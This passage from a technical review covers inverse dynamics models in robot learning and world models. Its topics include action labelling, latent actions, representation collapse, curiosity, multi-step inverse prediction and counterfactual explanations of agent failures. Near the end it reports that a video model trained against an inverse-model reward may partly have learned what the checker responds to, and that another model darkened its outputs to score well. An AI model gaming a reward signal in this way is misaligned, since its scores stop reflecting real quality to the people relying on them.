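Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining*, argue that earlier work concentrated on the video model and gave the inverse model little attention. Their system, DeFI, trains both models on large collections of human and robot video before connecting them. The inverse model learns without recorded commands, by inferring internal codes for the changes between frames. A smaller network then learns to convert these codes into commands for a particular robot.

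On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives a robot five instructions in a row, DeFI completed an average of 4.51 in an unfamiliar environment, compared with 4.33 for the best earlier system tested. Removing the large-scale training from only the inverse model lowered the average to 4.16, while removing it from only the video model lowered it to 3.28. Training both models this way therefore helped, but training the video model helped more. The inverse model's design also had a large effect, since replacing that model with a simple network reduced the average to 3.42.

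On eight tasks with a real arm, including stacking bowls and pouring water, DeFI succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best alternative. Each trial allowed up to 20 attempts, so these figures don't measure how often the robot succeeded on its first try. DeFI scored lower, at 51.2%, on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of its failures there to the video model, which had learned from real images and kept predicting realistic ones for a simulated robot. The inverse model then inferred the wrong actions from those images.

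DeFI is also harder to inspect than VERA because it doesn't produce a finished video for a person to watch. Its video model is a diffusion model, which would usually run many steps, but DeFI runs only one and passes the unfinished internal features to the inverse model. This takes about 150 milliseconds, compared with 250 for five steps, and the extra steps did not improve performance. Somebody could run the remaining steps separately, but the video might include details that were not in the features the robot used.

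### Labelling video with a small amount of recorded play

DreamGen used an inverse model to label computer-generated videos. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had earlier done the same with videos of people playing Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, to train an agent to play the game by imitation. They found about 270,000 hours of video online and kept about 70,000 after removing clips with logos, other overlays or the wrong game mode. These videos showed what happened in the game, but not which keys the players pressed.

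The researchers therefore paid people to play while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They trained an inverse model on 1,962 hours of this data and used it to label the 70,000 hours. On recordings held back for testing, the model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. A policy then learned to predict the labelled actions from earlier frames alone.

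Training the policy directly on the recorded play would mean predicting what somebody is about to do, which is much harder than working out what they have just done. In the corridor, the first operator moves right from cell 4 with probability 0.6, so even a perfect model of that operator can predict the next action correctly only 60% of the time. If the model is also given the robot's next position, cell 5, it can identify the action every time.

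The same applies to Minecraft. A player in front of a tree might chop it, walk around it or open a menu, depending on what they want, but the next few frames usually show which they did. An inverse model has to learn how the game responds to the controls, while a policy also has to learn what people choose to do. Baker and colleagues found that their inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings.

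The researchers could have used even fewer recordings. They trained inverse models on different amounts of play, used each model to label a smaller set of videos, and trained policies on the labeled videos. The policies learned to craft items only if the inverse model had at least 10 hours of data. Results improved quickly up to 100 hours and very little after that. The researchers estimate that enough recordings would cost about $2,000, while recording actions for as many hours of play as the online videos contain would cost millions.

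At first, the policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with the paid players' 5.44. The researchers then trained it further on videos of the early game, and after that with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, which no earlier agent had done. Reinforcement learning from a random starting policy achieved almost nothing, so the labelled videos had given the agent skills that it could not have found by trial and error.

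The paid players and the people in online videos may have had different habits, which matters because an inverse model depends on the behaviour policy that produced its training data. Consistent with such a difference, the policy trained on the online videos became worse at predicting the paid players' actions as training continued, but no worse at playing. Baker and colleagues suggest that either the style of play or the appearance of the videos may have differed.

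### Latent actions

Even a hundred hours of recorded actions may be unavailable. A video of a person folding a towel contains no robot commands. Some systems therefore generate their own action labels, called latent actions. *VideoWorld* (2025) traces this approach from LAPO through Genie to LAPA. LAPO trains an inverse model to infer the latent actions and a forward model to check them, and LAPA applies the approach to robot policies.

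*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the players' controls. One network takes the earlier frames and the next frame and outputs one of eight codes. Another predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Each code carries at most three bits, far too little to describe a picture, so training favours codes for the changes most useful for prediction, such as the character moving left or jumping.

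After training, a person can play the generated game by choosing the codes. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller, because the player has to try each code to find out what it does. They found that each code had a consistent effect across different starting images. In a separate model trained on robot videos, some codes moved the arm down, up or left.

The researchers also measured how much the codes affected the generated frames. They had the model generate frames from codes inferred from a real video, then from random codes, and compared both sets with the real frames. Random codes gave noticeably less accurate frames, so the generator was using the codes. This test doesn't show that a code corresponds to an action a player or robot could take.

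The training loss doesn't determine which code stands for which action. If code 3 means "left" and code 5 means "jump", swapping them throughout the model doesn't change its predictions. Linking codes to real controls therefore requires some recorded actions, though not necessarily many. In the game CoinRun, 200 examples were enough for a policy based on Genie's codes to match one trained on the true actions.

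A code may also describe a change that the agent didn't cause. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Genie's codes as abstract factors that influence the scene, not physical actions. Suppose a video shows a robot finger pressing a switch while somebody walks past in the background. The person changes far more pixels than the finger, so a code for the person's movement may improve the prediction more than a code for the press, even though a robot could not carry it out.

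In other cases, the video contains too little information to separate the actions. At the corridor wall, "stay" and "right" leave the same picture, so nothing in the video leads a model without labels to give them different codes. With only eight codes, actions that look slightly different may also have to share one. But if codes are allowed more detail, a code can carry a partial copy of the next frame instead of describing an action. Zhang and colleagues say that DeFI's limited set of codes helps prevent this. Replacing this set with unrestricted numerical codes reduced DeFI's CALVIN average from 4.51 to 4.20.

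Jang and colleagues compared latent actions with the output of an ordinary inverse model as labels for imagined videos. Both gave similar improvements when the researchers mixed the labelled videos with real recordings. But only the inverse model's labels could train a usable policy without real recordings, because they were robot commands and latent actions were not. Such a policy succeeded 20.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks.

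### Where labelling errors gather

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a 200-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, and the gripper closes over 4 frames and opens over another 4. An inverse model that labels every frame "no gripper movement" is right 96% of the time, but a policy trained on those labels would never pick up the cup.

The gripper is a common source of errors in practice too. *EVA* (2026), a paper on making generated videos easier for robots to follow, shows the commands that an inverse model inferred for a robot arm with six joints and a gripper. The commands were smooth when the generated video was coherent but fluctuated when it had visual flaws, especially for the gripper and the joint nearest to it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that errors in generated images were mainly at the gripper and where it touched objects.

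The arm's geometry probably explains this. Turning the base joint moves the whole arm across the image, so thousands of pixels provide evidence about the command. Turning the last joint or closing the gripper changes only a few pixels, and the object in the robot's hand may hide some of them. A flaw covering 50 pixels therefore has little effect on the estimate for the base but can completely change the estimate for the gripper.

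Some designs treat the gripper separately for this reason. The inverse model in *VeriTouch* (2026) uses one part of the network for the arm's position and another for the gripper. The gripper part relies mainly on local details, such as the visible gap between the fingers, and adjusts its estimate using the movement in neighbouring frames. The model was trained on 355 real and 540 simulated recordings, with a penalty for errors in the change from one frame to the next. This penalty should discourage the sudden fluctuations seen in flawed videos.

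Other errors occur because the action leaves no visible trace. VERA is less accurate when few pixels move, and it cannot infer forces from ordinary images. If a robot tightens its grip on a metal can, the frames before and after may be identical. A policy trained on the resulting labels could learn to close its fingers around the can but not to hold it firmly enough to lift it. The same problem arises when the torque equation is applied to the hand on the table, because the force changes but the position does not.

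*Veo-Act* (2026) instead limits the inverse model's role. Its inverse model follows the generated video while the arm approaches an object, and also predicts when delicate handling is about to begin. A policy that reacts to the robot's current sensor readings then takes control.

When the true actions are unknown, a researcher can check the inferred labels by carrying them out. Jang and colleagues did this by replaying the inferred commands in a detailed simulation of their humanoid robot. If the simulated robot closes its hand beside the cup instead of around it, the label is wrong, even if the labels are accurate on average. A successful replay shows that the commands work in the simulator, but they may not match the ones behind a real video, because another set of commands might have produced the same result.

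## Using inverse prediction to shape what an agent represents

An inverse model can be useful even when nobody needs the actions it infers. If it trains together with an encoder, the encoder has to keep the information needed to identify the action. The joint loss in the poking experiment worked partly this way. Inverse prediction therefore affects which parts of a scene a world model represents, and so which parts a person can later find in it.

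### Perfect predictions from a useless code

Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor has a camera, and the encoder gives every picture the code 0. A forward model that always predicts 0 then has zero loss for every action in every cell, but its predictions are useless for planning because the code contains no information about where the robot is. This is the collapse that DreamerV3's loss weights help to prevent. It can happen whenever training adjusts the encoder and the forward model together to bring predicted codes closer to actual ones, because the encoder produces the target as well as the input.

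Training with an inverse model penalizes collapse. If every code is 0, the inverse model receives the same input after every action and can only return a constant. Suppose the program writes left, stay and right as −1, 0 and 1, and the robot takes each action equally often. The best constant is then 0, with a mean squared error of 2/3. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Sensorimotor World Models* that the error can fall below 2/3 only if the codes contain information about the action, which means they can't all be the same.

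A designer can also prevent collapse by freezing an encoder pretrained on other images, training a decoder to reconstruct the picture, or pushing the codes towards a fixed distribution. Unlike inverse prediction, these methods give no special weight to what the agent's actions change.

### Rewarding an agent for surprise

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used inverse prediction to help agents explore environments that rarely give a reward. In their curiosity module, the inverse loss determines which features the encoder keeps. A forward model's error in predicting the next features becomes an extra reward:

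curiosity reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η sets the size of the reward. The agent earns more in places where it can't yet predict the results of its actions, and the reward shrinks as the forward model improves.

The choice of features matters because an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch leaves moving in the wind forever. Their motion never becomes predictable, so the agent keeps getting rewarded. But the motion doesn't help to infer what the agent did, so inverse prediction doesn't train an encoder to represent it.

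Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3D game in which the agent had to find a vest in nine connected rooms and received no other reward. When the agent started 350 steps away, neither an agent without curiosity nor one whose curiosity was based on predicting pixels ever found the vest. The agent with inverse features succeeded in about two thirds of runs. In another test, which started 270 steps away, the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with inverse features still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel version, which had solved the same task without noise, did much worse. An agent trained on curiosity alone crossed more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It got no further because it reached a pit that can only be crossed with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

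By design, the module ignores anything that doesn't help identify the agent's action. Pathak and colleagues write that good features should also cover things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. The inverse loss doesn't ensure this. If the movement of the road between two frames shows which way the agent steered, the other vehicle adds nothing to the prediction. It would help only when it changed the effect of an action, for example in a collision.

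The module can also keep rewarding the agent for triggering random events. Suppose a button rolls a die. To infer whether the agent pressed the button, the inverse model must compare the die before and after, so the encoder must retain the number on the die. The forward model can never predict the next number, so pressing the button keeps earning a reward.

### A ring of nine cells

Ruling out complete collapse doesn't guarantee a good code. Suppose the corridor has nine cells joined in a ring, so moving right from cell 9 leads to cell 1. Each cell looks different on camera, but the encoder keeps only the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3.

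| Code now | Cells | Code after "left" | Code after "stay" | Code after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 3, 6, 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

From any code, the three actions lead to three different codes, so the inverse model can always identify the action. Each action also leads to exactly one next code, so the forward model is always right too. But the code gives cells 1, 4 and 7 the same value, so an agent that relies on it can't tell whether it has reached a charger in cell 4. More one-step data would not help, because neither model has any one-step error left to correct.

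Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, describe the same problem in a ring of six cells with two actions. They solve it by showing the inverse model two states several steps apart and having it predict the first action taken between them.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 and takes four random actions, each equally likely to be left, stay or right. If the final code is 2, the robot is in cell 2, 5 or 8. The probabilities for its first action are then as follows.

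| Where the robot ends up | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 3/16 | 6/16 | 7/16 |
| Cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 8 | 6/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Code 2, cell unknown | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The only way to reach cell 5 is to move right four times, so the first action must have been "right". Of the ten sequences that end in cell 8, six begin with "left". The merged code hides these differences. Twenty-seven sequences lead to code 2, nine beginning with each action, so the inverse model can do no better than give each action a probability of 1/3. Over all possible final cells, its average −log p loss is 1.10, while a code that separates the nine cells allows a loss of 0.95, so training now favours the code that separates them.

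Two steps are enough to reveal the merger in this ring. If the robot starts in cell 2 and is in cell 4 two steps later, it must have moved right first, and if it is in cell 1, it can't have moved right first. The method's guarantee depends on the greatest distance between any two cells, which is four steps in this ring.

### What multi-step inverse prediction guarantees

Lamb and colleagues call their method AC-State. It picks a gap of k steps at random, up to a maximum, and minimises

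−log p(first action | code now, code k steps later, k)

This loss alone doesn't remove irrelevant detail. If a lamp in the background flickers on and off, a code with 18 values, one for each combination of cell and lamp state, predicts the first action just as well as a code with nine values, one for each cell. AC-State therefore also limits how much information the code can carry, aiming to find the code with the fewest values that still gives the lowest loss.

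Lamb and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this smallest code keeps exactly the part of the state that the agent can control or that affects its control. The proof assumes that this part has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any of them to any other within a fixed number of steps, and that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. The maximum gap must be at least the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. The rest of the scene may change at random but must never interact with the agent, and a single image must be enough to identify the state.

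The data must also cover every controllable state and action, and the behaviour policy must not depend on the background. If an operator moved right whenever the lamp was on, the lamp would help to predict the action, so the code would include it.

These assumptions exclude many robots, including any with continuous joint angles or a risk of permanent damage. Ivashkov and colleagues also cite later work that found exceptions to the guarantee. In some periodic environments, where an agent can return to a state only after certain numbers of steps, no finite gap is long enough. The proposed remedy is to add a forward model of the codes.

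Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in a grid, with virtual walls between some of them. They collected 14,000 images over six hours while a television played, lights flashed and people walked about in the background. A small network could identify the arm's position from AC-State's codes 99.83% of the time, compared with 86.75% for a one-step inverse model and about 21% for a forward model that generated images. The one-step model made the same kind of error as in the ring by merging the three positions in the middle row, which were several moves apart because of the walls.

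AC-State's codes are also easy to inspect. Since there are only a few, a program can count how often each action leads from one code to another and draw the result as a map, which a person can compare with the real grid. A decoder trained to turn the codes back into pictures showed the arm in the right place and left the television and lights blank.

### Training both models with one encoder

Sensorimotor World Models applies inverse prediction to continuous movements, where AC-State's guarantee doesn't hold. The system goes back to a gap of one step and trains the encoder on both losses:

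total loss = forward loss + λ × inverse loss

The inverse loss keeps information about the action in the representation, while the forward loss discourages information that is hard to predict. Training discourages the agent from representing an object that moves at random, because doing so increases the forward loss without reducing the inverse loss.

Ivashkov and colleagues first tested this on images of coloured dots, representing each image with a code of 64 numbers. When the actions moved a single dot in two dimensions, nearly all the variation in the codes lay in two directions. Adding a second, plainly visible dot that moved at random did not change this. With six controllable dimensions, the codes varied in six directions. Without the inverse loss, every image had almost the same code.

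In one test of this effect, a triangle always moved and turned, but the researchers varied which of these changes counted as actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from its code. When the actions controlled both position and rotation, the decoder produced a sharp triangle. When they controlled only position, it produced a round blur in the right place, because the code did not contain the triangle's direction. When there were no actions, the code collapsed.

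The ring shows that a code can merge distant states and still satisfy both a one-step inverse loss and a forward loss. No such merging appeared in the dot tests, where a square grid of dot positions produced a nearly square grid of codes. This is encouraging, but a result from one simple environment doesn't guarantee the same in others.

The researchers also used the model to plan in four simulated tasks. They compared it with a version that replaced the inverse loss with LeWorldModel's method, which spreads the codes out to match a bell-shaped distribution. The two versions did about equally well at moving between rooms, positioning a two-joint arm (Reacher) and pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T). At moving a cube with a robot arm, the version with the inverse loss succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the other version.

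The code may represent objects less clearly when the agent moves them only indirectly. In Push-T, the actions move a dot, and the block turns only when the dot pushes it. A linear probe, a simple model that reads a known quantity from the code, explained 99% of the variation in the dot's position but only 66% of the variation in the block's angle, compared with 93% for the angle with the bell-shaped distribution. A more flexible probe raised the angle results to 88% and 99%, respectively, which suggests that the code contained much of the information about the angle in a form that was harder to read.

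The weight λ also needs tuning. The best value was 0.1 for moving between rooms and 30 for Push-T. On Reacher, a weight of 0.1 led to planning that was hardly better than random.

### Separate codes for what the agent can and cannot control

A designer can also give uncontrollable things their own part of the code. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides a code of 192 numbers into 128 for the controllable part of the scene and 64 for the rest. Each part has its own forward model, but only the controllable part's model receives the action. An inverse model must recover the action from the controllable part. A second inverse model learns to recover it from the other part, while training adjusts the encoder to make this harder. CF-JEPA spreads its codes out as LeWorldModel does. It plans with the controllable part alone.

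To test the design, Byrd and colleagues added coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without covering the task. They trained and tested each model with these distractors. The table gives success rates in per cent. The distractor-free figures for the other two systems come from those systems' papers.

| Task | Distractors | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Models | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
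| Reacher | 0 | 86 | 66 | 61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Push-T | 0 | 96 | 83 | 78 |
| Push-T | 2 | 1 | 86 | 87 |
| Push-T | 64 | – | 27 | 57 |

On these two tasks, LeWorldModel was the best of the three on clean images and the worst with two rectangles. On the cube and two-room tasks, it was the worst even on clean images. Its published results for Reacher and Push-T are also better than the retrained version's tie with Sensorimotor World Models suggests. One difference is that the retrained version used one frame at a time, while the original used three for Push-T.

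Sensorimotor World Models collapsed on Reacher despite its inverse loss. With two distractors, its codes varied in effectively one direction, down from nearly four. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the arm is too thin to provide a strong training signal. An inverse loss penalizes a collapsed code, but training can still end with one if it doesn't find a better code.

CF-JEPA did better on Push-T with two distractors than with none. The researchers suggest that the part of the code meant for uncontrollable things must contain something, and a clean Push-T image shows nothing uncontrollable. Some information about the block may therefore have ended up in that part, where the planner couldn't use it. In support of this, probes recovered the block's position and angle more accurately from the controllable part when the model had trained with distractors. So the part labelled "uncontrollable"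 may also hold information about things the agent can control.

Byrd and colleagues also found that success on the cube task stayed the same when they moved the camera so that the robot was out of view. The commands in this task set the position of the robot's hand directly, so the planner needs the goal's location but not the arm's. A high score, such as the 84% for Sensorimotor World Models, is therefore poor evidence that a model represents the robot. In a similar task with 16 distractors and commands for individual joints, CF-JEPA brought the cube within 3 cm of its goal 53% of the time, compared with 38% for Sensorimotor World Models and 36% for LeWorldModel.

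### Forward and inverse objectives for language-model agents

Collapse is not a danger when the forward model predicts text from the environment, because training can't change the text to make it easier to predict. Inverse prediction may still help an agent to learn which details matter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, added both objectives to the training of language models that act through text commands. The same network chooses actions, predicts the next text observation, and infers the command that led from one observation to the next:

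total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ₁ × forward loss + λ₂ × inverse loss

The extra losses reuse the agent's own attempts at the task, so they need no new data. Their weights start at 0.1 or 0.2, depending on model size, and fall to zero by the end of training.

The researchers used two tests: ALFWorld, which describes household tasks in words, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate on ALFWorld was 77.4% with the full method and 72.8% without the extra losses. On WebShop, the corresponding rates were 67.0% and 56.8%. The ALFWorld gain of 4.6 points is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was nearly 4 points. With a stronger reinforcement learning method, the success rate rose from 86.7% to 91.8% on ALFWorld and from 67.4% to 74.2% on WebShop.

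The forward loss mattered more than the inverse loss on ALFWorld. Removing the forward loss lowered the success rate to 71.9%, slightly below the result without either objective, while removing the inverse loss lowered it to 73.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that ALFWorld's observations often reveal the action. If the text after a command says that a drawer is now open, inferring the command teaches the model little. The inverse loss mattered more on WebShop, whose pages contain much more irrelevant text. Removing it lowered the success rate to 64.5%, compared with 66.0% for removing the forward loss.

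The gains shrank when the weights were kept constant and nearly disappeared when the weights started at 0.4. The finished agent is harder to inspect because the forward loss has almost no influence by the end of training, while the policy keeps changing. A person can still read the network's prediction of what will follow a command, but that prediction may no longer reflect what the network uses to choose its actions.

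### An approaching vehicle

A representation trained by inverse prediction can leave out something a person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a road, and its camera shows a vehicle approaching. The pavement's movement between two frames is enough to show whether the robot drove forward or stopped. The vehicle doesn't help to identify the action, and its speed and path are hard to predict from one image, so the inverse and forward losses both favour a representation that omits the vehicle.

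A decoder could then mislead an inspector. If vehicles appear at one spot in 5% of the training images, a decoder trained on squared error will draw that spot as a blend of 95% empty road and 5% vehicle, which looks like empty road. The inspector might conclude that the robot expects the road to be clear, when its code contains no information about vehicles. The blurred triangle was easier to interpret because every direction was equally common, so the missing information left a visible blur.

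A more direct check is to give the encoder two images that differ only in the vehicle. If the codes are identical, the forward model can't predict anything about the vehicle from them, and a policy that receives only the code can't react to the vehicle. If the codes differ, they contain information about the vehicle, although the policy may not use it.

How the operator drives the robot during training can affect what the encoder represents. Suppose light braking is hard to see in two successive frames, and the operator usually braked when a vehicle came near. Representing the vehicle then helps predict "brake", which it would not do if the operator had braked at random. Ivashkov and colleagues mention this effect as a limitation, because the encoder can also come to represent irrelevant things that happen to coincide with certain actions.

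AC-State doesn't guarantee that the representation will keep other vehicles either. Lamb and colleagues count an obstacle that blocks the agent as part of the state to keep, and a vehicle can block a robot. But the proof requires that part of the state to change deterministically, and another driver's decisions don't meet this condition.

One solution is to represent uncontrollable things separately and let the policy use them. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) splits the world model into one branch for changes that depend on the agent's actions, another for changes that don't, and a third for the fixed background. In a driving simulator, the second branch predicted how other vehicles would move over the next several steps, and the policy received these predictions along with the controllable state. The agent drove worse without the inverse loss, and also when the policy received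 only the current uncontrollable state instead of its predicted future. Each branch produces its own part of the predicted image, so a person can see where the model expects other vehicles to be.

The designer still has to decide in advance whether uncontrollable things matter. For simulated robots in front of a moving video, Pan and colleagues discarded the uncontrollable branch when choosing actions. Their model treats controllable and uncontrollable changes as independent, but if the agent's car brakes, the driver behind it will probably brake too. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the system to allow occasional influences between the two parts. CF-JEPA still assumes that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable one, and Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that a person working next to the robot would break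 this assumption.

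## Showing people what an agent expected

When an agent does something odd, a person can use its models to investigate. A forward model shows what the agent expected from the action it took, and what it would have expected from a different one. An inverse model shows which action the agent infers caused a change in the situation. A reverse model shows what situation would have led the agent to take the other action.

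### Four questions about a missing wall

Suppose the corridor robot has a camera that shows the floor just ahead. On some training days, a barrier filled cell 3 and a yellow line crossed the floor in front of it, visible from cell 2. Somebody has since removed the barrier but left the line. The robot now stays in cell 2, although the charger is in cell 5. Its models learned from the first operator, whose habits were the same whether or not the line was there.

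| Question | Model receives | Model returns | Correct answer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent expect from "stay"? | cell 2 with line, stay | cell 2 with line | cell 2 with line |
| What would it have expected from "right"? | cell 2 with line, right | cell 2 with line | cell 3 |
| Which action does it infer if the robot remains in cell 2? | cell 2 with line, before and after | right 0.857, stay 0.143 | stay |
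| What situation would have led to "right"? | right, ending in cell 3 | cell 2 without line | cell 2, with or without line |

The first answer is correct, so it doesn't reveal a problem. The second reveals the mistaken belief, which a person can check by commanding the robot to move right. The third also reveals it, because the command "right" would leave the robot in cell 2 only if something blocked the way.

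The inverse model can also hide the mistake. If a person drives the robot over the line into cell 3, the training data contains no matching transition. An inverse network may still return "right" because the robot moved one cell to the right. That label would be correct even though the forward model predicts that the move is impossible.

Only the fourth answer identifies the line, which the person could then remove. But that answer depends on the outcome the person supplies. The forward model predicts that "right" will end in cell 2 with the line ahead. If the person supplied that outcome, the reverse model would return cell 1, or cell 2 with the line, and neither explains why the robot stayed. The answer also depends on what the state contains. If the state held only the cell number, the reverse model would return "cell 2", where the robot already was.

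### The kitchen experiment

Singh and colleagues tested whether answers to the fourth question help people who are not AI experts. They trained a reverse model alongside DreamerV3, whose latent world model served as the forward model. The two models had 25 million parameters each and learned from the same stored experience. To train the reverse model, they reversed each stored sequence, paired each image with the action that had led to it, and removed the data on rewards and on whether the episode continued. The reverse model learned to predict the earlier latent code, which a decoder turned into an image.

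The agents worked in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They had to gather ingredients on a 15 × 15 grid and make coffee with kitchen devices. They could see only their inventory and a small area around them. The recipes included lava and milk straight from a cow, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. The researchers trained each of the four agents in a fixed layout, then altered each layout in a different way.

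Seventy people watched videos of the agents failing or wasting time. For each video they also saw four snapshots, one from the moment the agent left the best route and three from random moments. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have expected to see before taking the right action. The other 33 saw no generated images. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

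| Tampering | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked access to an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. The first scenario was the hardest, probably because people had no reason to suspect an object that the recipe didn't use. Only one person in the group without images diagnosed it correctly, fewer than the roughly two expected from guessing. Even with images, only 10 of the 37 people got it right.

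In surveys after the four scenarios, the group with images reported greater satisfaction with the error reports, more trust and lower mental workload. The evidence was weakest for trust (p ≈ 0.034, compared with 0.0036 for satisfaction and 0.0001 for workload). Participants took about as long per scenario with the images (3.55 minutes on average) as without them (3.68 minutes), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

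### Does the generated image explain the agent's choice?

The image is supposed to show a situation in which the agent would have taken the preferred action. The reverse model learns which situations came before that action in the stored experience. This is slightly different because earlier versions of the policy chose many of those actions, and the current policy might choose differently.

In the corridor, the operator moved right just as often with the line as without it, so the reverse model's output, "cell 2 without line", reflects only where "right" leads to cell 3, not what the agent prefers. To find out the agent's preferences, a person has to give the policy both versions of cell 2. The line explains the agent's behaviour if the policy chooses "right" only when the line is absent, but that explanation is wrong if the policy stays in both.

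The same test would work in the kitchen, but a generated image may differ from the real scene in several places. A person would have to change one object at a time and run the policy each time to find out which one mattered. Singh and colleagues measured whether participants could identify the tampering. They suggest people could use the images to change an agent's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not study this directly.

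The agents were also unusually easy to explain. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted them so that small changes would make them fail. They argue that any agent will sometimes fail in a complex environment, which is true, but overfitting also makes the explanation easier to produce. A reverse model that has seen only one layout can do well by reproducing that layout. The participants may have been comparing the altered kitchen with something close to a picture of the original, and a photograph taken before the tampering might have helped them as much. If the agent had been trained in thousands of kitchens, the reverse model would have no single original to reproduce, and many earlier scenes could fit the same action.

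The control group received no explanation, so the experiment shows that the images were much better than nothing, but not whether they were better than an old photograph or the forward model's prediction. Singh and colleagues warn that the reverse model depends on how well the agent has explored, so its images may be unreliable for situations far from those the agent usually met in training.

The increase in trust is harder to interpret than the increase in accuracy. All the participants had just watched four agents perform badly, yet the group that saw images trusted the agents more. That could be reasonable if the images helped people understand when the agents would fail, but a convincing image might raise trust even if it were wrong. An experiment could test this by including some misleading images, which should lower people's trust if it is well-founded.

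### Tracing an outcome back to its causes

A person investigating an accident may want to go back many steps, to the moment when it became hard to avoid. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, studied this problem for world models that people build as test environments for an agent. They proved that such a model can run backwards, one step at a time, only if

p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, all actions) = p(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

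Given the next state and the action that led to it, the other actions must give no further information about the earlier state.

The ordinary five-cell corridor fails this condition. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3. If it moves right twice, its last action takes it from cell 4 to cell 5. If it tries to move right a third time, it stays in cell 5. The final cell and the last action are the same in both cases, so a reverse model can't tell the cases apart from those two inputs alone, but it could from the full list of actions.

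In a ring of cells, by contrast, a step "right" that ends in cell 5 always began in cell 4. An environment can run backwards like this if the next state and the action determine the previous state. It can also run backwards if its outcomes don't depend on its past, or if the agent's actions don't affect it.

Even when the condition holds, the reverse probabilities depend on how often each state occurs, as Chelu and colleagues also found.

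If an environment isn't reversible, a person can still use the full record of actions and observations to calculate how probable each starting state was. Rosas and colleagues call these probabilities retrodictive beliefs. Suppose the robot could have started anywhere in the corridor. It moves right twice and first sees the end wall after the second move, so it must have started in cell 3. From cell 4 it would have seen the wall one move earlier, and from cell 2 it wouldn't have seen it yet.

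They also found that making a world model smaller can make it harder to understand. The smallest model that reproduces an environment's behaviour may need negative "probabilities". It still predicts correctly, but nobody can sample a sequence of states from it, because an event can't have a negative chance of happening. Someone who wants to follow events backwards may therefore need a larger model. These results assume that the model reproduces the environment exactly, which learned models rarely do.

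An exact model is useful for finding out what caused an event, and an agent's own model is useful for finding out what the agent has learned. Working backwards from cell 3, an exact model of today's corridor would show the robot crossing the yellow line, while the agent's reverse model would show a floor with no line.

### The round-trip check

Often nobody can see what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, but a person can still check the forward and inverse models against each other. The forward model predicts the outcome of that action, and the inverse model infers an action from the prediction. If the inferred action differs from the original, at least one of the models may be wrong.

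Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, used this check on models that generate Minecraft video. They gave each model a starting image and 15 actions, then inferred the actions from the generated frames using Baker and colleagues' inverse model. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of real actions that the inverse model found with the share of its labels that were right. The 700-million-parameter version of MineWorld scored 0.70. The inverse model scored 0.87 on real footage, so even a perfect video generator would probably not reach 1.

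The researchers then trained the video models with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward when the inverse model recovered more of the original actions. MineWorld's score rose to 0.81. When they instead rewarded similarity to the real frames, the score rose only to 0.71, and the model learned to make its videos darker because some of the training footage was dark.

The reward and the score both relied on inferred actions, so part of the improvement could have come from learning what the inverse model responds to. But the generated videos also became more like real ones on a separate statistical measure, and people preferred them in a small comparison. *Matrix-Game* (2025) also uses inferred actions to measure how well a generated game follows a player's controls.

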